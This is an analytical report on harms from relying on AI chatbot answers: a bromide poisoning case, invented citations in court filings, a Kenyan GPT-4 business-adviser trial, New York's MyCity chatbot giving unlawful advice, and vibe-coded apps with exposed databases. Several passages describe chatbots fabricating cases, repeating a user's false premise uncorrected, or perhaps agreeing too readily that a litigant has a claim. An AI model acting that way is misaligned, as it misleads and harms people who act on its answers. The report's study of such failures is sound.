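*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide he bought online. After three months, he came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold after he tried to leave. They traced his symptoms to bromide, a chemical once common in sedatives. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay.

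The poisoning itself is well established. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per liter, more than 230 times the top of the normal range, and his symptoms improved as doctors treated him.

The chatbot's role is less certain. The man said he had consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide could replace chloride. The doctors had no record of the conversation but inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. The man's account is therefore plausible, but the doctors could not confirm what he had read.

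Cutting out chloride was his own idea. He had studied nutrition in college and wanted to run a personal experiment. The doctors think the answer he saw was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. If so, it may have correctly answered a question that left out his intended use, much as the shop owner's question left out who set the hours. OpenAI responded to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* by pointing out that, under its terms, its services are not for diagnosing or treating health conditions.

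In a second report, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, describe a patient who developed psychosis for the first time while using a chatbot. They say it remains unclear how far such cases are new illnesses that chatbots cause rather than existing problems that get worse. The timing is consistent with the chatbot having contributed, but one patient's history cannot show what would have happened without it. The harm also differs from that of following a single piece of wrong medical advice, so the case adds little evidence about overreliance.

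Case reports can show that a harm is possible, but not how common it is. OpenAI says more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every day, according to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026), so even a very rare harm would produce many cases. Doctors are also more likely to write up a strange poisoning than an ordinary delay in seeking care. If someone stays home for two days because a chatbot suggested they had indigestion, the hospital may record only that the patient came in late.

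### When care is delayed or too expensive

Chatbots could do the most good where the alternative is no care. The strongest figure in their favor comes from NOHARM, in which doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following the advice of any model tested. Wu and colleagues rightly argue that the comparison should include the harm of inaction.

That figure doesn't apply well to a layperson at home, though, because many of the actions in NOHARM are tests, prescriptions and referrals, which a patient cannot order. A person who can't afford a doctor may learn from a chatbot that they need one and still be unable to go. People without a chatbot can also look for help elsewhere. The control group in the trial by Bean and colleagues could search the web and read the NHS site for free, and it chose the right care about as often as the people with chatbots.

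A chatbot is probably most useful to someone short of money when it helps them decide whether a medical visit is worth paying for. Wrongly recommending a visit then matters, as does wrongly advising against one. An unnecessary appointment that may be a minor nuisance to a person with good insurance could use up money that another person needs for medicine. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a high rate of over-triage in nonurgent cases, and these errors would do the most harm to the poorer users who are supposed to benefit most.

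The case for chatbots is stronger at night, when most clinics are closed. A study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, cited in *CARE-Bench*, found that questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night. If a chatbot recognizes a stroke, someone who would have waited until morning could go to hospital sooner. Results from the textbook emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test suggest that a chatbot can recognize an emergency when the description is clear, and SymptomAI suggests that a good interview makes the description clearer. But neither study followed people to see whether they got care sooner or recovered better.

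For now, it makes sense to treat a chatbot's warnings differently from its reassurances. A warning that symptoms could be an emergency is a good reason to call a doctor or an emergency line, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed emergency. Reassurance that the symptoms are probably minor is based only on what the user thought to mention.

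## Court filings by self-represented litigants and solo lawyers

A mistake in a court filing is more likely to be discovered than a bad health decision made at home. The other side benefits from finding errors, the judge has to decide whether the argument is sound, and both can look up the cases it cites. If a cited case doesn't exist, the judge may say so in a public decision. Courts therefore have the best record of people acting on false AI answers. Many of these people are self-represented litigants, who conduct a case without a lawyer ("pro se" in the United States).

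Court records capture only some kinds of AI error well. When a filing cites an invented case, the opponent can check whether the case exists and has a reason to tell the court that it doesn't. If a chatbot wrongly persuades someone not to sue, or to accept a low settlement, no opponent will complain and no judge will hear of it.

### The Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions involving AI hallucinations in April 2025. His database includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. This is usually a fake citation, but it can also be an invented quotation or a false description of a real case. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, although Charlotin includes a few decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed.

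Bloomberg Law's look back on 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, reported a total of about 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year. By November 23, 2026, the total had reached 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12 and found that 885 of its 1,492 US entries, or about three in five, involved self-represented litigants, while 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

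Smaller collections from other countries show a similar or larger share. The barrister Matthew Lee put 64% of his entries in this group in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), though the collection includes suspected and disputed cases. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found that self-represented litigants had submitted the fake cases in 87 of 111 decisions (78%).

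The quarterly number of decisions has recently started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the unfinished fourth. He mainly credits better AI models and tools. Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. He appears to have added over 200 decisions from before 2026 since around the end of 2025, as the database's current total implies about 944 from that period.

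#### What the count leaves out

An error enters Charlotin's database only if someone files it, the opponent or judge notices it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. As Macintosh Zheng points out, this kind of research cannot detect fake citations that get past everyone in the courtroom.

For this reason, the database can't show how often filings made with AI contain errors. Suppose people used AI for 10,000 filings and 100 of them ended up in the database. That could happen if 2% contained a fake case and half of those were recorded, or if 10% did and only one in ten of those were recorded. Lee also warns that his percentages don't show whether litigants without lawyers make more errors than lawyers do, since nobody knows how many filings each group made with AI.

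Charlotin says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The known cases are few compared with the number of lawsuits. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted 41,490 new US federal civil cases with a self-represented party in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases. But the small number of known cases is reassuring only if courts catch most AI errors, and there is no good estimate of the share they catch.

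### From a request to a dismissed case

In *Staley v. City of Elba*, a federal case in Alabama, a self-represented plaintiff's filings cited and quoted cases that do not exist, according to Charlotin's summary. The defendants pointed this out in their own filing. In March 2026, the court noted the problem but imposed no sanction. It dismissed the lawsuit for failure to state a claim, which means that the law would offer no remedy even if the plaintiff's account were true.

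The summary does not include the plaintiff's questions to the chatbot or the chatbot's name. The database marks the AI tool as "implied", as it does in most cases, because the court inferred that the plaintiff used AI without naming a product.

Asking ChatGPT for a legal document can produce a fake citation. In a Princeton University experiment for *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave each of eight ChatGPT models 92 prompts asking for documents like those in which courts had found fake cases. They looked up more than 8,000 citations in the responses and counted a citation as fake if the case didn't exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases.

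About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fake, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o models of mid-2024. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The documents contained about 11 citations on average. If the errors were independent, roughly half of documents that length would contain at least one fake at the 6.57% rate, compared with about 13% at the 1.23% rate. The rise shows that a newer model isn't always safer for this task. It doesn't contradict Charlotin's explanation for the recent fall, because GPT-5.1 is no longer current.

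#### What happens to the litigant

Courts usually respond to self-represented litigants with a warning. In *Ford v. Sherwin-Williams*, for example, a federal court in Kansas suspected AI use because a case name and its reference did not match. The court cautioned the plaintiff and mentioned a standing order about possible sanctions but did not impose any.

The database page lists 35 entries for self-represented litigants dated from March 31 to April 8, 2026. Of these, 25 record a warning, an admonishment or no penalty. In four, a court dismissed a claim or case, or approved a dismissal. In one of those four, an Oregon appeals court dismissed a woman's challenge to a utility regulator because she had submitted invented citations. The other six entries include struck filings and a recommendation that the litigant pay costs.

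Fines are less common. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 self-represented US litigants in the database who had received monetary sanctions since the second half of 2023. Courts can be much harsher with lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Among US entries that list a dollar amount for a lawyer, Vaquill found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000, though these amounts include the other side's legal fees.

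Besides being penalized, a litigant whose best argument rests on an invented case may have no time to find another, and the judge may read the rest of the filing with more suspicion.

### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

A lawyer with a subscription to a legal database can catch most invented cases in under a minute. The lawyer types in the reference and gets either nothing or a different case. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the reference for a supposed decision about grand jury subpoenas leads to a case called *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

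Checking citations is harder without a subscription to a commercial legal database, but the gap has narrowed. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, which draws on a collection of more than 18 million citations. It gives non-experts a fairly accurate way to detect invented cases. The lookup may still fail to find a real case if the collection doesn't include it, or if the reference uses a commercial database's own numbering, as some do.

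The larger obstacle may be that people don't know they need to check. Liu and colleagues note that self-represented litigants are often unaware that AI can invent cases. An invented citation with a realistic case name, volume and page number gives them no reason for suspicion. Rules that require litigants to certify their citations don't solve this problem, since a person who believes the cases are real will sign in good faith.

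Misdescribed cases are harder to catch than invented ones because looking up the citation finds a real decision. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a rule about what a plaintiff must prove in a defamation case. The decision does not contain that rule. A person has to read and understand the decision to discover this.

| Error | Lawyer with a paid database | Litigant without one |
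|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looks up the reference | Can use a free lookup, but may not know to |
| The case is real but does not support the point | Has to read the decision | Can often read it free, but may misunderstand it |
| A later court overturned the decision | Uses a citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case | May find no free equivalent |
| The argument gives away a point or omits a better one | Has to know the law and the client's case | Has little basis for noticing |

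Lawyers miss these subtler errors too. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. He presumably already had the training to read the decisions, so more skill would have helped only if he had used it.

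If better models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the database could shrink faster than the underlying problem. Hicks reports that even the strongest models in a recent test sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A judge who reads a brief with these errors may simply conclude that the litigant has a weak case.

### Why so many of the lawyers work alone

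In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, analyzed 114 US cases from Charlotin's database in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that a court or opponent had linked to AI. The decisions dated from June 2023 to October 2025. Some cases involved more than one firm, so there were 129 firms in total, counting two government offices.

| Size of firm | Number | Share |
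|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 or more lawyers | 11 | 8.5% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Solo lawyers and small firms made up 90% of Pfefferkorn's total. This figure alone does not show that they are more prone to these errors, because Pfefferkorn does not give their share of comparable court filings. Their rate of recorded errors would equal that of larger organizations if they made 90% of such filings, and would be about six times as high if they made 60%. Pfefferkorn describes the US legal profession as dominated by solo and small practices, so at least some of the 90% reflects how many there are.

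The type of work may also matter. Lawyers for plaintiffs accounted for 56% of the cases and lawyers for defendants for 31%. If small firms do more of the court work where people draft briefs with AI, they will have more errors on record even if their briefs are as reliable as those of large firms.

A solo lawyer also has no colleague to read a brief before it goes to court. This is a plausible cause, but the data do not isolate it. Firms with 2 to 25 lawyers still account for two-fifths of the total. Colleagues help only if one of them reads the cited cases, and they can also introduce errors, since a lawyer may sign a brief that an assistant or another firm drafted. Two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers are on the list, and UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a large firm that an Illinois court ordered to pay $49,500 after a brief misrepresented the law 14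 times.

Limited access to paid databases seems a weaker explanation. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases named an AI tool. Of those 34, 18 involved ChatGPT, but six involved tools from Westlaw and three involved tools from Lexis, the two best-known legal databases. By October 2026, Vaquill had found products made for lawyers in roughly 30 to 40 of the 117 US lawyer entries that named a tool. At least some of these lawyers probably had the means to check their citations.

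Time pressure fits the evidence better. Liu and colleagues report that lawyers commonly blame a lack of time for not checking, and Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads, poor support and family or health problems. Solo lawyers who cite invented cases usually have the expertise to recognize them but don't check. Self-represented litigants may not know they need to check, and may be unable to judge what they find.

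### More people are suing without a lawyer

AI may also affect who goes to court. Shah and Levy, doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California, studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those of prisoners. The share involving a self-represented party was roughly 11% for about two decades, before rising to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

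Almost all of the growth came from people bringing lawsuits. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 19,705 cases a year from 2015 to 2022 and 39,167 in 2025, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. Filings rose steeply in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where drafting a complaint is much of the work, but barely rose in areas such as patents.

Shah and Levy also compared how cases ended before and after capable chatbots became available, counting only those that finished within 180 days.

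| Outcome for the self-represented party | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| The party lost | 19% | 13% |
| The party won | under 1% | under 1% |

The mix of outcomes changed little even though the number of cases grew quickly. This is somewhat surprising, because one might expect easier drafting to bring in weaker claims. However, a 180-day limit leaves out longer cases, which may end differently.

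A second study found worse results for complaints that looked AI-written. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined self-represented plaintiffs' complaints in two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. It flagged complaints that scored high on a combination of even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that are common in AI text. Some people write like this without AI, so the flag is only a rough guide.

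Flagged complaints had about a third more legal citations per thousand words than the others, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Among cases that ended in a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones (about 3 of 47) and 8.4% of the others (about 28 of 333). These are too few wins to show a difference.

The higher dismissal rate does not prove that AI made the complaints worse. Flagged complaints came more often from apparent first-time filers (79% versus 70%), who might make more procedural mistakes with or without AI. People with weak claims may also be more likely to use AI because no lawyer will take their case.

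#### Whether AI caused the rise

Shah and Levy call their study descriptive and do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they still attribute too much of the increase to AI. It cites rising household debt, which leads to lawsuits and leaves people unable to pay lawyers, and the federal government's retreat in 2025 from enforcing consumer and civil rights law.

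The debt explanation fits some of the evidence poorly. People who fall behind on payments usually become defendants, but the increase was among plaintiffs. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts give to people who cannot afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The retreat from enforcement could explain part of the large jump in 2025, but not the rise the year before.

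The Georgetown reply also objects that the published benchmark for the software Shah and Levy used to detect AI text did not include legal text. They ran the software on 1,600 complaints, some of them by lawyers, and it flagged 18% of those from early 2026. Their study does provide a partial test on legal text, because the software flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. False alarms seem rare, though the software may miss AI text that someone has edited.

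AI probably caused a good part of the rise, given the rise's timing and its concentration in cases that depend on drafting. Nobody has shown how large that part is. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts said in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that no one has established whether AI is driving lawsuits that would not otherwise have reached court.

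### Access to justice or access to filing

Cohen-Sasson argues that AI has helped people draft legal documents without helping them obtain legal remedies to the same degree. Levy told Law360 Pulse that more people are entering court but still very rarely win, so it is unclear whether they are getting more justice.

The Georgetown reply presents the same outcomes more favorably, citing that self-represented litigants now lose 6% less often and settle 3% more often. These figures are percentage points, and they omit the rise in dismissals. Losses and dismissals together fell only from about 79% to 76%. The data also do not show what the settlements were worth or whether AI contributed to the change.

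More people may be getting something from their lawsuits, even if each person's chances have not improved. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. For each additional settlement, there were about two and a half additional dismissals. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how much the settlements paid and how much money and time the failed lawsuits took. The federal filing fee is $405, and a failed case can also take months of the plaintiff's time and leave the defendant with legal bills.

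Courts also face more work. By mid-2025, a self-represented case generated 38% more docket entries in its first 180 days than before capable chatbots. Each entry is a filing, order or other event that may need attention. Georgetown Law objects to describing these litigants as a burden, and activity also rose by 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers.

Cohen-Sasson suggests that the dismissals happen because chatbots lead more people with weak claims to sue. Drafting a complaint used to take enough work to discourage some of these people, and a lawyer might have told others not to sue. A chatbot removes much of the work and may agree too readily that the person has a case. Someone who sues on that advice can lose even if every citation is real, so the Charlotin database cannot capture this kind of overreliance. Neither study observed what chatbots told litigants, so this explanation remains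 a hypothesis.

A litigant's alternative to using AI matters as much as the outcome of the case. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, contacted about 80 lawyers and organizations about suing universities that had rejected his son. None would take the cases, so his realistic alternative was not to sue. He and his son used AI to draft the complaints, and he has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them.

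James Tyminski, a lawyer for defendants, described the opposite situation to Law360 Pulse. A self-represented plaintiff filed five or six very long amended complaints, which Tyminski believes she wrote with help from AI. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski thinks a lawyer could have recovered something for her. If he is right, a litigant with little money may do best to buy an hour of a lawyer's time before filing, to find out whether the claim is worth bringing and whether a lawyer would take it.

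## Small firms and household money

No one checks an ordinary business decision as an opponent checks a court filing, and owners often cannot tell whether a chatbot's advice helped or hurt them. Researchers can estimate the advice's average effect by giving an AI adviser to a randomly chosen half of several hundred owners and comparing the two groups' business results.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan business owners

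*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 small business owners in Kenya between May and November 2023. Their businesses included poultry farms, clothes shops, food stalls and internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Most made a monthly profit of about $15 to $340.

The team gave 322 of the owners a WhatsApp contact connected to GPT-4, which they had instructed to act as a mentor to Kenyan businesses with little money. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and an owner could type a number to read more about one of them. The other 318 owners received standard business guides from the International Labour Organization. Hardly anyone seems to have used the guides, since only one owner mentioned them when describing changes to their business.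 Both groups reported their revenue and profits in three surveys before the trial and four in the two months after it began, and 97% of owners completed all seven.

On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference to profits. According to the final appendix by Otis and colleagues, owners who had the adviser later made an average monthly profit of 25,987 Kenyan shillings, compared with 25,699 for owners without it.

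The team had also planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses were above and below the median before the trial. The table gives the effects from the 2024 versions of the paper, in standard deviations of an index that combines revenue and profit.

| Owners | Effect of the AI adviser | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
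| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Gap between the halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

The version in the journal *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, expresses these effects in money. The weaker owners did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, and the stronger ones "may have benefited by over 15%."

Both percentages are imprecise. The interval for the weaker half runs from a loss of about 3% to a loss of about 15%, and the interval for the stronger half runs from a loss of about 2% to a gain of about 30%. After a correction for testing several groups, the loss among weaker owners is still statistically significant at the 5% level, but the gain among stronger owners is not. There is better evidence that the adviser affected the two groups differently than that it helped either group.

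The results also depend somewhat on the statistical method. They were weakest when the team put revenue and profit on a scale similar to a logarithm, which the team considers unsuitable because many values are close to zero. The owners also reported all the figures themselves. Those who had received a free AI adviser might have exaggerated their success out of politeness, which could explain part of the gain among stronger owners but not why weaker owners reported doing worse.

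The direction of the result was surprising because in earlier experiments with tasks such as customer support and business writing, the weakest workers had gained the most from AI. They could often use its text with little change, but a business owner who receives five suggestions still has to decide which one suits the business, find the money for it and carry it out.

### Harder questions or worse choices

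The researchers have given two explanations for the split. In the February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues argued that weaker owners asked the adviser about harder problems, such as a shop close to bankruptcy or a competitor who had undercut them. Owners in a better position asked questions such as how to expand a cereals shop that was already doing well.

To measure this, the team used software that represents the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers. They compared each question with two benchmarks, one about a business in serious trouble and one about a business with few problems. Questions from stronger owners were 0.22 standard deviations less similar to the troubled benchmark, but the interval ran from −0.47 to 0.04, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when the team counted each message separately. In the draft, the team called the evidence weak.

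Hard problems could explain why the advice failed to help, but not why the weaker owners who used it did worse than those in the control group, who presumably had equally hard problems. If the adviser caused the loss, its users must have done something that the others did not. The draft suggested that they had spent money on recommendations that brought in too little.

Later versions dropped the emphasis on harder questions. The team sorted the questions into ten topics and found no clear differences between the groups. It also trained a model to predict from an owner's messages whether the business was weak or strong, and the model was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. A model trained on the adviser's answers did no better. A large difference in the questions is therefore unlikely, though such a general test could miss a modest difference in difficulty.

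The newer explanation is that the two groups chose differently from similar advice. The average owner received about two dozen suggestions, some generic and some specific to the business. When the team asked owners what they had changed, stronger owners with AI were about 10 percentage points more likely to mention the adviser than stronger owners without it. They also used more unusual words, which the team takes as a sign of more specific changes. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the team's article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the examples of one owner who began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café and another who started selling cold sodas to people waiting at a car wash.

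Weaker owners who had the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising more often. The estimates in the table come from the final appendix and adjust for how much each owner wrote.

| Owners who mentioned discounts or advertising | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 41% | 53% |
| Stronger half | 55% | 50% |

The rise among weaker owners is statistically significant, but the fall among stronger owners is not. The rise could lower profits, because a shop that cuts its prices by 10% and sells the same amount loses 10% of its revenue while its costs stay the same.

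But the table also shows that discounts and advertising can't be harmful in themselves, since strong owners without AI mentioned them about as often as weak owners with it. If these moves caused the losses, they must have suited the weaker businesses badly, or the owners must have carried them out badly. The trial did not measure how much any one change earned or cost, so the data fit this explanation but don't prove it. The researchers describe the text analysis as exploratory.

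The team divided owners by revenue and profit and did not test their judgment, so the claim in the article for managers that the stronger owners had better judgment is also uncertain. An owner with savings and a busy location can try selling cold sodas and stop if nobody buys them, while an owner with neither may have little to try except a discount.

Inexperience with AI is another possible cause, but the evidence for it is poor. The article says that 80% of the owners had never used generative AI, but the appendix reports that 36% used ChatGPT at least weekly before the trial. The effects also did not detectably differ between frequent users and everyone else.

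The trial doesn't clearly fit the definition of overreliance, because nobody can say which of the suggestions were wrong. "Advertise more" may be good advice for one salon and bad advice for another. People in the British health trial had a similar problem when they received a list of possible conditions and could barely tell which were right. The team also told the Kenyan owners at the start that the adviser might give incorrect or unhelpful advice, and encouraged them to think carefully about what to implement.

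### Other trials with small firms

The trial of the Kenyan adviser found no detectable average improvement in business performance, and less profitable firms lost money compared with similar firms. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes these results too favorably when it says that the adviser improved business performance, but not for less profitable firms.

The question matters to a growing number of businesses. In a World Bank survey of firms with at least five workers, about 20% of firms in six developing countries had recently used a chatbot in their operations, compared with 34% in the United States. Even among Nigerian firms that kept mainly handwritten records, 21% used AI in some form.

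Newer trials that tested something different have found larger benefits. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 high-growth startups, the treated firms learned how other companies had reorganized their work around AI. They then found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

This is good evidence that some firms can profit from AI once they know where to use it. It doesn't help much in judging whether owners should follow a chatbot's advice, because the researchers gave the firms examples from other companies and left them to find their own uses. Founders of high-growth startups probably also know more about their products and technology than the average shopkeeper knows about employment law. As in Kenya, the benefits were uneven, with the largest revenue gains at or above the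 90th percentile.

The World Bank also describes a Czech program that combined training, learning from other firms and exposure to various AI tools. The program raised AI adoption by 26% and increased firms' growth. Because the firms received all three together, the growth may have come as much from the training and the new business contacts as from the AI.

The trials closest to the Kenyan one have not yet reported results. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment with 332 owners in Kampala, half of whom received an AI mentor that focuses on understanding customers and increasing demand. The experiment is due to end in December 2027. Researchers have also registered trials in Indonesia (*The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, 2026) and Tanzania (*The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI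 on the Self-Employed*, 2026).

These trials could show whether the Kenyan result holds with newer models. David Holtz, one of the Kenyan study's researchers, told Columbia Business School that the study's AI adviser was "just a few tweaks away" from benefiting the great majority of owners. He may be right, since GPT-4 is long out of date and a newer model could get more details about the business before suggesting anything. But if weaker owners lost money because they chose badly from a long list of suggestions, better suggestions will help them only if the list is shorter or no longer includes bad ones.

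Surveys without a control group can show how much people rely on AI tools, but not whether they benefit. MAIA's *Results*, a page by the developer of an AI tool for farms and small businesses, reports on an outside evaluation with coffee farmers in Colombia. Of those surveyed, 55% said they had followed the tool's recommendations in the past three months, and another 25% said they had partly followed them. The share of businesses with two kinds of formal registration rose from 2% to 17%. The tool may account for some of that rise, but estimating how much would require a comparison with similar farmers who did not use it.

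### New York City's business chatbot

A chatbot's mistakes about the law are easier to document than its bad suggestions about prices, because a legal question usually has an answer that someone can look up. A well-known example is the MyCity chatbot, which New York City launched in October 2023. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and answered business owners' questions about city rules.

In March 2024, reporters at the news site The Markup wrote that when they tested the chatbot, it told them an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, which state law forbids. It also said that a store could refuse cash, although the city had required stores to accept it since 2020, and that landlords did not have to accept tenants who pay with government housing vouchers, although turning tenants away for this reason is illegal in New York.

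MyCity's errors were about rules that owners run into regularly. They appeared on the city government's official website, which would seem to be the best source on city rules. An owner who asked ChatGPT and then checked its response with MyCity might have felt sure of a wrong answer.

The city kept the chatbot online. Eric Adams, then the mayor, acknowledged that it was wrong in some areas but argued that a new technology has to be used in the real world before its problems can be fixed. The city strengthened the notice on the page to say that the answers were not legal advice, although answering owners' legal questions was a large part of the chatbot's purpose.

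In January 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, said the city would shut down the chatbot. He called it unusable and said closing it would save money.

The Markup's tests show that the chatbot gave unlawful advice, but not how often, because the reporters were looking for errors and did not sample the questions that owners had asked. The tests also do not show whether any business kept its workers' tips or turned away a tenant because of an answer. If one did, the worker or tenant would have suffered most of the harm, and might never have learned that a chatbot was involved.

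### Software whose owner cannot read it

Small firms also use AI to make things they could not make themselves, including software. A person describes an app in ordinary language and an AI tool writes the code. This is called vibe coding when the person accepts the code without reading it. Some of the most serious mistakes in software do not stop it from running, so a non-expert cannot rule them out by seeing that the app runs.

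Suppose a salon owner asks an AI for a booking app that lets customers log in to see and change their own appointments. The owner tries it with a few friends, and everything works.

In many apps of this kind, the page in the customer's browser requests appointments directly from a database. The page requests only that customer's appointments, but someone with a little technical skill can change the request to include everyone's. To stop this, the database needs its own rule that each customer may read only their own records. If the AI tool leaves the rule out, the app looks the same to the owner and to every honest customer.

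The owner's tests therefore have almost no chance of catching the error, however many the owner runs, because they check only whether authorized people can get in and never whether anyone else can. The app's finished look may also discourage questions, as Anthropic's data on documents and code suggested. The owner may not learn of the missing rule until customers' details have leaked.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had said publicly that he wrote none of its code. In February, the security company Wiz reported that its researchers could read the site's whole database because the rules that should have restricted access were missing. The database held about 1.5 million agent login keys, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages. The researchers could also change posts. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours of hearing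 from Wiz.

Schlicht is a technology entrepreneur, so he is not a typical non-expert. If anything, the case is more worrying for the salon owner, who would know less about what to ask for. But Moltbook attracted security researchers because it was famous. A salon's app might stay exposed for years without anyone noticing, or without anyone bothering to steal from it.

In 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for the coding company Replit, scanned 1,645 apps built with a competing tool, Lovable, and displayed in its public showcase. In 170 of them, about one in ten, outsiders could reach data that the database should have protected, including names, email addresses, financial details and keys to other paid services.

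Palmer worked for a competitor of Lovable, but other people could test the flaw themselves, and it was listed in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. Lovable disputed the listing, arguing that each customer is responsible for protecting the data in their own app, but a customer who has never heard of database rules is unlikely to know how to do that.

The one-in-ten rate applies only to apps in the showcase, which may be better than average because their makers were proud of them, or worse because many were quick experiments. The scan looked for one type of flaw, so some of the other 1,475 apps may have had different ones. It also did not establish how many of the makers could read code, or compare the apps with similar ones by professional programmers, who also leave databases open.

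Coding tools have improved a lot since early 2025, and several now scan for missing rules. Lovable had added such a scan by the time Palmer published his results. He objected that it checked whether a rule existed but not whether it worked. A rule that lets everyone read everything would pass, and the owner would see a reassuring result.

### Tax, savings and consumer rights

Most tests of chatbots on household money questions, like most tests of medical chatbots, score the answers but do not study what people do with them. In November 2025, the British consumer organization Which? published one of the broader comparisons. Its experts scored six AI tools' replies to 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. Perplexity came first with 71%, ChatGPT scored 64%, and Meta AI came last with 55%. The scores covered qualities such as clarity and usefulness as well as accuracy,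 so they do not mean that ChatGPT was wrong 36% of the time.

One question was how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a tax-free British savings account. The real allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to pay in too much.

Which? had planted the error, but people also make such errors by accident. Someone who misremembers the limit will put the wrong figure in the question and, because they believe it is right, won't notice that the answer repeats it. An accountant would probably correct the figure before discussing investments.

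In response to another question, about claiming a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies that charge for this as well as to the free government service. Such an answer can cost someone money even if everything in it is true. A person who checks whether the company exists and really obtains refunds will find that it does, and may never learn that they could have kept the whole refund.

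Which? warned that customers could breach their contract by following Google Gemini's advice to withhold payment from a builder whose work had gone wrong. As with the shop owner's Saturday worker, the advice may sound fair to someone who does not know the law, but following it could give the other side a legal claim against them.

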